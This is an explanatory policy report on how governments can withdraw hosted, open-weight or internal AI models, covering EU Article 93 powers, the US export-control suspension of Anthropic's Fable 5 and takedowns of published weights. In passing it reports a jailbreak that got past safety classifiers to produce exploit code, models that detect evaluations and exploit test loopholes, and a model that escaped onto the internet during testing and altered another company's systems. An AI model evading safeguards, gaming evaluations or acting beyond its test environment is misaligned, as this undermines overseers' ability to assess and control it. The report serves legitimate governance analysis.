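# What governments can and cannot do to stop open-weight, foreign or internally used AI models

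## What stopping an AI model involves, and who can order it

Stopping an AI model means preventing some or all people from obtaining it, using it or building on it. A government with full legal authority to demand this can still fail because strangers already have copies, the developer is in another country, or the model runs only inside the company that made it. How effective an order is depends on a few technical facts about models and on which public body issues it.

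### What a model is and how people reach it

An AI model is a file, or a set of files, containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To train a model, the developer runs large amounts of data through it and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. For a leading model, this occupies thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Running the finished model to get outputs is called inference, which takes far less hardware and leaves the weights unchanged. Most of the models that worry governments are general-purpose, a term the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

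Anyone who has a trained model's weights and enough hardware can run it without any connection to the developer, so shutting down the developer does not stop copies held elsewhere. The weights are also easy to move. One trillion weights at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours.

People get access to a model in one of three ways. With a hosted model, users send requests over the internet and the weights stay on machines that the developer or its partners control. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and anyone may download them, usually from a model repository (a site that stores weights) such as Hugging Face or ModelScope. With internal deployment, only the organisation that developed the model uses it. Access to many models changes over time. A company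 uses a model internally, then sells access to it, and some companies later publish the weights. Firms that had no part in making an open-weight model often offer it as a hosted service too. An official should therefore check how people can get the model on the day of the order, rather than rely on its launch announcement.

### Four meanings of "stopped"

In the mildest sense, stopping a model means that no new copies appear. Repositories take the file down, and the people who hold it do not pass it on. An official can check the repositories remotely by trying to download the file and by searching for its hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that is the same for every exact copy. The search will miss any copy that someone has compressed or trained a little further, because changing a single byte changes the hash. Copies that people share privately leave no public trace.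 If the weights never left the developer, the evidence is in its storage logs, which record who read the file, and in a full account of its backups.

A second meaning of stopping a model is that the public gets no service from it. This is the easiest to verify. Investigators open test accounts in several countries, with resellers as well as with the developer, and see whether requests fail. However, a company can retire a product name and serve the same weights under another. Investigators can check for this by putting a fixed set of questions to the model before the order takes effect and to the company's remaining products afterwards. A close match across many answers doesn't prove that the weights are the same, but it is a good reason to demand the server logs.

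Ending all use of a model, including by the developer's own staff, is much harder. To show that this has happened, an official needs a complete list of copies and, for each copy, either proof of deletion or a lock that someone other than the holder controls. Nobody can compile that list for weights that have been public, so the most anyone could show is that use has fallen.

Finally, an order may prohibit further training, so that nobody uses the weights to build a stronger model. This matters more than it used to because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training. An order that prohibited only new training runs "from scratch" would still allow all of that work. Evidence of a breach would come from records of chip use and from checkpoints, the intermediate copies of the weights that training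 software saves. A checkpoint dated after the order is a clear sign that training continued. Even full compliance would not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a different model on the first one's outputs, unless the model also stopped producing outputs.

Stopping a model can mean ending public service, internal use or training, and an order may achieve one without the others. A company that receives a withdrawal order (a binding instruction to stop offering a model) can comply fully by ending public service that day, while still using the model in its own laboratories. An order to stop "use" may leave it unclear whether training counts. Whoever drafts the order has to specify the intended result, and should decide at the same time what evidence the developer must hand over.

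### Four questions to answer first

Before drafting an order to stop an AI model, an official needs to know who holds a copy, who runs it, who owns the machines it runs on, and which country's law applies. Anyone with a copy could bring the model back after a shutdown. Whoever runs the model is the obvious recipient of the order, but if they refuse, the owner of the machines may be able to cut the model off. The applicable law determines whether any of them must comply.

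The table shows the answers to the questions for three models. The hosted and internal models are invented. The open-weight model is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, according to the web page of NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government testing body.

| | Hosted: a US company's chatbot model | Open-weight: GLM-5.2 | Internal: a US company's unreleased research model |
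|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds a copy? | The developer, perhaps also its cloud partners | Z.ai and everyone who has downloaded the file; no register exists | The developer |
| Who runs it? | The developer, for its customers | Anyone with the file and enough hardware, including firms that sell access | The developer's staff and its automated systems |
| On whose machines? | The developer's, or those of a cloud host (a company that rents out computers) | Users' own machines and cloud hosts in many countries | The developer's, or a cloud host's |
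| Under which country's law? | US law, plus the law of each place where the company offers the service | Chinese law for Z.ai; for every other copy, the law where its holder and machines are | US law, plus local law for any machines abroad |

An order to stop the chatbot may need to reach only two or three companies. An order to stop GLM-5.2 would have to reach an unknown number of people. The research model has a single holder, but an official must first learn that it exists. These answers can change suddenly. If somebody leaks the chatbot's weights, for example, its answers start to resemble those for GLM-5.2.

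### Institutes that test

Several governments have set up institutes to test frontier models, but these institutes are not regulators. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The page just cited uses a longer name for it because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

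NIST gives the centre the task of helping industry write voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models, including for hidden backdoors. None of these tasks gives it the power to order a company to do anything. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to testing before and after release. That access depends on their consent. The centre can test open-weight models without the developer's consent because it can obtain the files itself. NIST staff evaluated the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and later GLM-5.2. An adverse finding on either would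 not have removed any copy already downloaded.

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British government's technology department, likewise tests models and publishes research but cannot order the withdrawal of a model.

Test results still matter because the body that orders a model stopped needs grounds for doing so, but they have become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The evidence that justifies stopping a model may then emerge only after the public has the model.

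### The European Commission's power under Article 93

In the European Union, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can both test a general-purpose AI model and act on the result. It works through its AI Office. Its powers come from the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that follows the Act, explains that these powers are exclusive to the Commission. National authorities cannot withdraw such a model themselves, but they can ask the Commission to use its powers.

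*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers: demanding documents and information, evaluating a model, and taking measures against it. Article 91 covers the demands. Under the European Commission's text of Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and may ask for access to it, including its source code. It may do so when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm across the Union from the most capable models.

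The key provision is short. The European Commission's text of *Article 93* allows the Commission, "where necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider do any of the following:

- take appropriate measures to comply with its obligations under Articles 53 and 54;
- mitigate a risk, where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level";
- "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

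The evaluation condition applies only to the second item. On the wording alone, the Commission could therefore ask for a withdrawal without evaluating the model first, as long as it can justify the step as necessary and appropriate. It probably wouldn't try this outside an emergency. The AI Office may begin with a structured dialogue, and if the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission may make them binding and close the matter.

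It is not entirely clear what "withdraw" and "recall" require of a model. The European Commission's text of *Article 3*, which contains the Act's definitions, explains both words only for AI systems, the products that people build around models. Withdrawal is any measure to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall is any measure to get a system back from the deployers who have it, take it out of service or disable its use. If these definitions also apply to models, a withdrawal would end new supply in the Union, and a recall would help end use by businesses that already have the model. Neither definition covers further training. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the 2026 amendments did not change either definition.

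Article 93 lets the European Commission "request" measures from a provider, and fines back up those requests. Under the Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A developer with €100 million in turnover could pay up to €15 million, or 15% of a year's sales, while one with €40 billion could pay up to €1.2 billion. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion.

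Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice may then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments where it covers how amounts are set, but its first paragraph only empowers the Commission to impose fines, so it is unclear whether the Commission could penalize a provider for each day it refuses to comply. Neither Article 93 nor Article 101 gives the Commission a way to switch off a model directly.

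The Commission's power under Article 93 is also limited. It applies to providers, meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market, so the Commission cannot use it against a cloud host, a repository or a person with a downloaded copy. It covers providers based anywhere if they place a model on the Union market. However, the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, as well as specialised models. *The EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that a narrower model, built for biological research or for finding flaws in critical software, could be highly risky and still fall outside the systemic-risk rules.

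The European Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical dialogue with providers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said publicly that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) treats this remark as a new step. In late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Staffing may slow the Commission down. Christoph described the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and outside evaluators as scarce.

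### The United States

The US has no statute for recalling an AI model. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) reports that the framework technology executives signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary self-regulation. An official who wants to compel a developer therefore has to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, and the June 2026 directive discussed in the next section is an example. Officials could use export controls, which require a licence before listed goods, software or technology go to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They could also use the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence.

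When officials use a law written for another purpose to stop an AI model, the law's original conditions still apply. Export controls, for example, depend on who receives the technology and where, so an order under them can cut off foreign users while a model that officials consider dangerous stays on sale to Americans. US officials therefore have to decide first what they need to end, whether that is copies of the model, public access to it, all use of it or further training, and then look for an existing power that covers it.

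## Withdrawing a hosted model when the developer is within reach

In June 2026 US officials chose one of those existing powers and used it within a day, placing two models from the AI company Anthropic under export controls. Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide that evening. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial model already in wide public use. Almost everything about the case favoured the government, so it is a good comparison for open-weight and foreign models.

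### From the Amazon report to the letter

Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners, who use it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic protected it with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. A technique for getting past such safeguards is called a jailbreak.

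Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found one. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that the government learned of it almost by accident. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day.

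Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that a couple of weeks earlier they had threatened export controls because the company had given Mythos access to a foreign organisation that the White House believed had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic cut off the organisation's access.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours urging Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with the government on the vulnerabilities, according to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information and promised nothing. According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at 1pm Eastern time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security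 threat" but giving no further details.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, later said that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to the company told Axios that it had not refused to resolve the issue. Both accounts could be honest, because an official who has set a 90-minute deadline might regard a request for more time as a refusal.

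The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21pm. From then on the company needed a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (quoted in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. He used an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends privately to tell a single company that it needs a licence, and which takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

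The ban also applied inside Anthropic's own offices. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". A Canadian engineer in San Francisco therefore lost the right to use the models, as did a customer in Toronto. US citizens and lawful permanent residents did not count as foreign persons.

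As written, Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans. But it applied immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off all users to comply. By about 10pm, less than five hours after the letter came, users had lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Checking passports at sign-up would have solved only part of the problem. Many people use a model indirectly, through workplace software that sends it requests automatically, and the developer may see only the employer's account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that a ban on foreign nationals may also cover this indirect use.

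The outcome depended heavily on that gap in Anthropic's records. A developer that could verify nationality might have kept Fable 5 on sale in the US.

### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, but by the next day the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use that model again. The approved list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, Bove reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed under the licence requirement. Commerce withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day.

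In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

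Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Ordinary programmers are affected too, because the classifier flags harmless coding requests more often and passes them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic already let the government test models before release, and it now also offered expanded early access, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. The executive order of 2 June had only invited developers to share their models.

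### The security case and the objections

The government was worried about the Mythos-class model underneath Fable 5. Models of this class can find previously unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks, and Anthropic had said they were too dangerous for general release. If a jailbreak removed the safeguards, anyone with an account might gain those abilities. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A White House official told Politico that the administration had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings.

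*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) also reported, from an unnamed source, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. The basis for the suspicion was unclear, and Anthropic said officials had never raised it. If officials did believe it, a fast private letter was a reasonable choice, because a public procedure lasting weeks would have left the model running and made its weakness public.

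Critics objected first to the secrecy. Lutnick gave Anthropic no specifics, and the company wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed it, S&P Global (2026) reports. In August a group of senators still described the concern as undisclosed and complained that the two sides had settled the matter out of public view (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Other developers did not know what sort of finding would bring them a similar directive.

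The second objection was that Congress had created the instrument for a different purpose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had not treated remote use of cloud software as an export. A person who types a question into Fable 5 never receives its weights or source code, so Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat the answer as a release of the model's technology. Lutnick had also justified the ban by citing a rule about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, even though the ban covered Britons and Canadians.

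Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic and finds the legal basis plausible. He thinks export controls apply most clearly to the weights themselves. But an order covering only the weights would have done the least to stop the model. It would have left ordinary customers connected, since the weights never leave the servers, and shut out foreign researchers at Anthropic, including some of those needed to fix the problem.

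### Why the shutdown worked

Officials needed only a decision from Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic had not published the weights, so users had no copies to run after the service ended, and nobody had to identify users or search for files. Customers could also reach the model through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but those are US companies too, and access there also ended.

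The penalties were credible because Anthropic's headquarters, leadership and much of its business were within reach of American courts. The company also had commercial reasons to settle. It relied on federal contracts and had filed for a stock market listing after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove observes that open hostility with the administration could have hindered the listing.

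Anthropic was also willing to obey, and complied the same evening, although it called the order a misunderstanding. Given the doubts about the legal basis, a more combative developer might have asked a court to suspend the order and kept the service running in the meantime, at the risk of prosecution. Instead, a customer sued. Legion LegalTech asked a federal court on 23 June to annul the order, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

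Test requests could confirm that the public service had stopped, provided they covered more than the main website. Testers could also check the places Greenberg Traurig lists in its advice to business customers: alternative names for the model, software that automatically picks the newest version, and vendors that still route requests to a suspended model.

The letter did not require Anthropic to delete anything. The company kept the weights, its American employees could still use them, and it restored Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. This was an advantage for officials who wanted a pause while they investigated, but would have been a serious defect for officials who wanted the model gone.

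### The substitution problem

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic tried the single exploit demonstration on eight other models, and all eight reproduced it. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom the company had shown the report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that normal defenders would ask.

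Stopping one model removes a capability only if no other available model has it. This is the substitution problem. Of the eight models, five came from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, so officials could have withdrawn seven by sending letters to both companies, if both complied. They could not have withdrawn the eighth, Kimi K2.7, this way because anyone could already download its weights.

An administration official told Axios that the government left other models alone because none of them surpassed the bar Mythos had set. The official and Anthropic were talking about different capabilities. Anthropic meant the tasks in Amazon's report, for which there were plenty of substitutes, while the official meant the underlying model's full hacking ability, which Anthropic itself described as greater than any other model's. Shutting down Fable 5 did nothing to prevent the tasks in the report, but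 it closed one possible route to the full hacking ability. How much that helped depends on how likely this jailbreak, or a later one, was to unlock that ability. Anthropic found that this one did not, and the government did not disclose its evidence for thinking otherwise.

Before signing an order, officials can check whether other models could do the same harm. They would define the specific harmful task, run it on the strongest models still available, including open-weight ones, and compare success rates and costs. Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that starts with much the same comparison. A jailbreak scores low on "capability gain" if widely available tools, including weaker models, can already do the same thing. On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability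 and whether Commerce had evaluated them all against one standard. Their questions, in Office of Representative Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), would make a sensible checklist for the next order.

An order to withdraw a model still has some value if the best remaining model is a poor substitute. Suppose the withdrawn model completes a harmful task in one of every two attempts, and the best remaining model in one of every 20. An attacker then needs 20 attempts on average instead of two. At $5 an attempt, the expected cost rises from $10 to $100, which might deter a bored teenager but would make no difference to a foreign intelligence service.

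Withdrawal can also push people towards models that nobody monitors. Anthropic kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks and shut down successful attacks. Someone who runs Kimi K2.7 on their own hardware leaves no such record with a developer. Defenders lose access to the withdrawn models too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, said in The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026) that the controls kept allied governments from using the models just when they were supposed to be strengthening their defences.

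Officials did hold back one likely substitute. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners on 26 June and delayed the full public launch. Officials could make this request because OpenAI was a US company that still controlled every copy of its model, whereas restricting Kimi K2.7 would have meant asking everyone who had downloaded it.

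## Weights that are already public, and the time before they are

A government that wants to withdraw an open-weight model like Kimi K2.7 can order the developer and the main repositories to delete the files, and many people who would have used the model will then not bother to look for it. But the government cannot recover the copies that people already hold, which is why Bengio and colleagues treat publication as irreversible. A state that wants to control who has a model therefore has to act before the weights are released. After that, it can make the model harder to find and riskier to use, and prepare for the harm.

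### A withdrawal order, step by step

The first order goes to the developer, which can delete its download page, close any hosted version and stop issuing updates. Officials should also demand the hash of every file it published, a list of the sites it uploaded to and any download records. They will need these for the later steps, and only the developer has them.

Governments should also check the model's licence. The quickest way to get a file off a website is usually a notice from the copyright owner, but many developers have given up the right to send one. Many open-weight models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, which is irrevocable by its own terms, so a developer that changes its mind has no copyright claim against people who repost the weights. GLM-5.2 was released under the similarly permissive MIT licence, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. For models like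 these, the state has to issue its own order to each site.

Repositories can delete files on notice, whatever wider duties a state gives them as businesses. Hugging Face is a US company and ModelScope belongs to the Chinese company Alibaba, so an American order binds Hugging Face but not ModelScope. Repositories can find exact copies of a model by hash, and other copies by name or by the label where uploaders state which model they started from. Someone who wants to evade the search can leave that label blank. Bengio and colleagues nevertheless consider removal from the big platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

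Each mirror, a site that duplicates another site's files, needs its own removal order because it has its own operator, host and country. A volunteer can open a new one in an afternoon. Officials can ask search engines to drop links to mirrors. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, points out that the Chinese company DeepSeek's weights stayed freely downloadable after Italy banned its app.

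Peer-to-peer sharing is even harder to stop because there is no central server to shut down. With BitTorrent, the most common system, everyone who downloads a file also sends pieces of it to other people. A newcomer needs only a short line of text, called a magnet link, to join. A state can order websites to delete the link and trace some participants through their internet addresses, but the sharing continues as long as the people still online have all the pieces between them.

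Copies also remain on private disks. Companies and universities known to use the model will usually delete it if ordered to, and can certify that they have done so, but most individual holders are anonymous. Download counters are little help because they count requests, and one automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times. A ban on possession would persuade more people to delete their copies, but investigators would still have to find the rest.

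Even very large models are easy to store. The weights of Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, take up about 1.56 terabytes and fit on a single drive. Far more people can store K3 than run it, because running it takes a rack of specialised chips.

The last step concerns derivatives, the models people have made by altering or further training the withdrawn one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes how users repeatedly change a model and upload the result, until nobody can say who is accountable for it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, many of them derivatives.

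A derivative model has a different hash from the original, but investigators who have both files can compare the weights. Light retraining usually leaves enough similarity to show a common origin. They can't make this comparison when the derivative is available only through someone else's hosted service.

The order also has to specify which derivatives it covers. This is easy to decide for a compressed copy but difficult for a hospital's note-taking tool built by retraining the withdrawn weights, because the hospital may depend on the tool and the retraining may or may not have removed the dangerous ability.

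Officials should repeat their checks after a week and again after a month. They would try the old addresses, search for the hashes and names, and look for companies that sell access to the model under a new name. New uploads at the second check mean people who have the model are replacing copies faster than the authorities remove them.

### The arithmetic of deletion

If 100,000 people downloaded a model and 99% of them deleted it, compliance would be remarkably high, but 1,000 copies would remain, and any one of them would be enough to republish the model.

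The table shows how likely this is. If each of 1,000 remaining holders has a one-in-1,000 chance of reposting the file, the chance that none of them does is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one repost is about 63%.

| Share of holders who delete | Copies left | Chance of a repost if each holder's chance is 1 in 1,000 | Chance of a repost if each holder's chance is 1 in 100 |
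|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 10 | 1% | 10% |

These figures are probably too optimistic. They assume that people who keep a copy are no more eager to share it than anyone else, but those who ignore a deletion order are likely to include the people most eager to share. The model can also spread again quickly. If the number of copies doubled every day, a single repost would become more than 1,000 copies in ten days.

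### Five attempts to withdraw published files

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights only to researchers who applied. A week later somebody shared the weights for all four sizes, about 220 gigabytes, through BitTorrent and posted the link on the message board 4chan. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face did. On 20 March Meta sent a copyright notice to GitHub, a site for sharing software, about a script that downloaded the weights, and GitHub removed the script the next day.

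By then a programmer had released software for running LLaMA on a laptop, and a Stanford team had trained a derivative called Alpaca for less than $600. The torrent kept circulating. Businesses were more cautious because Meta's licence prohibited commercial use. In April the AI company Together and several partners started RedPajama, a project to build a replacement that companies could use legally.

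Microsoft withdrew a model much faster, but that did not stop copies from spreading either. Its researchers published WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and took it down within about a day, saying they had missed a required toxicity test. The news site 404 Media reported that others had already reposted it. The Apache licence allowed them to, and hosting companies later sold access to the largest version. The researchers had announced three sizes but posted the weights of only two, so nobody outside Microsoft had the third to repost.

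In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generating models, banned models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. Many users had been making sexual deepfakes with them. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute had just counted almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, mostly on Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads. Users expected the ban and organised an archive on the chat platform Discord. In July 404 Media found more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face. That is far fewer than the Oxford researchers had counted, so the ban may have made many of the models harder to find, but nobody knows how many copies exist elsewhere.

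The 3D-printed gun files are an older example. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, published designs for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them more than 100,000 times in two days, *Forbes* reported. The State Department then told the group to take them down, citing weapons export controls closely related to the rules Commerce used against Fable 5 thirteen years later. The group complied, as Anthropic did, but users had already put the files on The Pirate Bay, a torrent site, and they remained available.

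In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that mixed many people's cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. Treasury said users had laundered more than $7 billion through it since 2019. The service ran mainly on programs stored on the Ethereum blockchain, which thousands of computers maintain together, and nobody could delete them. The website went offline, GitHub took down the code, and Circle, which issues a digital coin tied to the dollar, froze coins at the addresses Treasury had listed.

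Money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by 68% in the 30 days after Treasury sanctioned it, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. But the programs kept running, and deposits rose again while the sanctions were still in force. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, reposted the code for teaching and research. A federal appeals court ruled in November 2024 that Treasury had exceeded its powers, and Treasury lifted the sanctions the following March.

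### What removal achieved

Removal did not eliminate the files in any of the five cases, and acting faster would hardly have helped. Microsoft took about a day and the State Department a few days, and both were too late. Giving notice made things worse at Civitai because users had time to build an archive. A state that goes ahead with a takedown should therefore serve its orders on the developer and all the repositories at once, without announcing them first.

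Removal did reduce use. The money flowing into Tornado Cash fell by two-thirds within a month, even though anyone with the technical skill could still reach the programs. The effect on businesses depended on whether they faced legal trouble. Companies looked for a substitute for LLaMA because its licence prohibited commercial use. Hosting companies sold WizardLM-2 openly because its licence allowed it and no authority had told them to stop. Deleting the developer's page doesn't end commercial use, so a state that wants to end it has to make it unlawful.

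A withdrawn model also stops receiving updates, so it gradually falls behind newer models and becomes less attractive to everyone, including criminals. But people who keep using it for harmless purposes get no security fixes.

Whether all this justifies a takedown depends on how the harm arises. Sexual deepfakes come from large numbers of people with little skill or patience, so making the models harder to find may spare many victims. A biological attack might need only one capable group, which would look for a surviving copy, so cutting the number of users by two-thirds would give very little protection.

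### Review before release

A state has much more control while the weights are still on the developer's machines, as the unpublished third version of WizardLM-2 shows. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 but didn't publish the weights until 11 days later. During those 11 days, the White House accused the company of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions. Only the Chinese government could have ordered Moonshot to keep the weights private.

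The main American arrangement for reviewing models before release comes from President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It tells agencies to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they choose together with the government. A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware.

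The order explicitly states that none of this authorises mandatory licensing or approval of new models. If reviewers find something alarming, they can ask the developer to delay release, but they need some other legal power to require it. Export controls might provide that power. Commerce could argue that posting weights on a public site requires a licence because it makes them available to foreigners. It would have to do so before publication, because US export rules generally exclude technology that is already public. Commerce has not tried this against an open-weight release.

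In August the White House left open-weight models out of the review. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the unpublished framework that puts the order into practice defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also includes a statement that none of its provisions restrict open models after release. During a review, the developer must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log who uses it.

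The next day, Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told companies they might add open-weight models later. A month after that, there was still no usable definition of a covered model. One person told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the government's position was that companies know when they are making one. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had not published the framework by 13 October.

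The exemption exists partly because a voluntary review relies on companies wanting to be on good terms with the US government, which Chinese developers have little reason to care about. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was never the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen models. But this doesn't explain why American open-weight developers are also exempt, since they could take part as their closed-model competitors do.

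MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, finds it absurd that Meta's next model, Muse Spark 1.2, should escape the scrutiny a closed model receives because Meta plans to publish its weights. During a security test, the previous version, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1, got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems.

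A better argument for the exemption is that open-weight models usually trail closed ones, so by the time an open-weight model reaches a given level of ability, the public can already use closed models at that level. The extra danger from publishing the weights, which researchers call marginal risk, may then be small.

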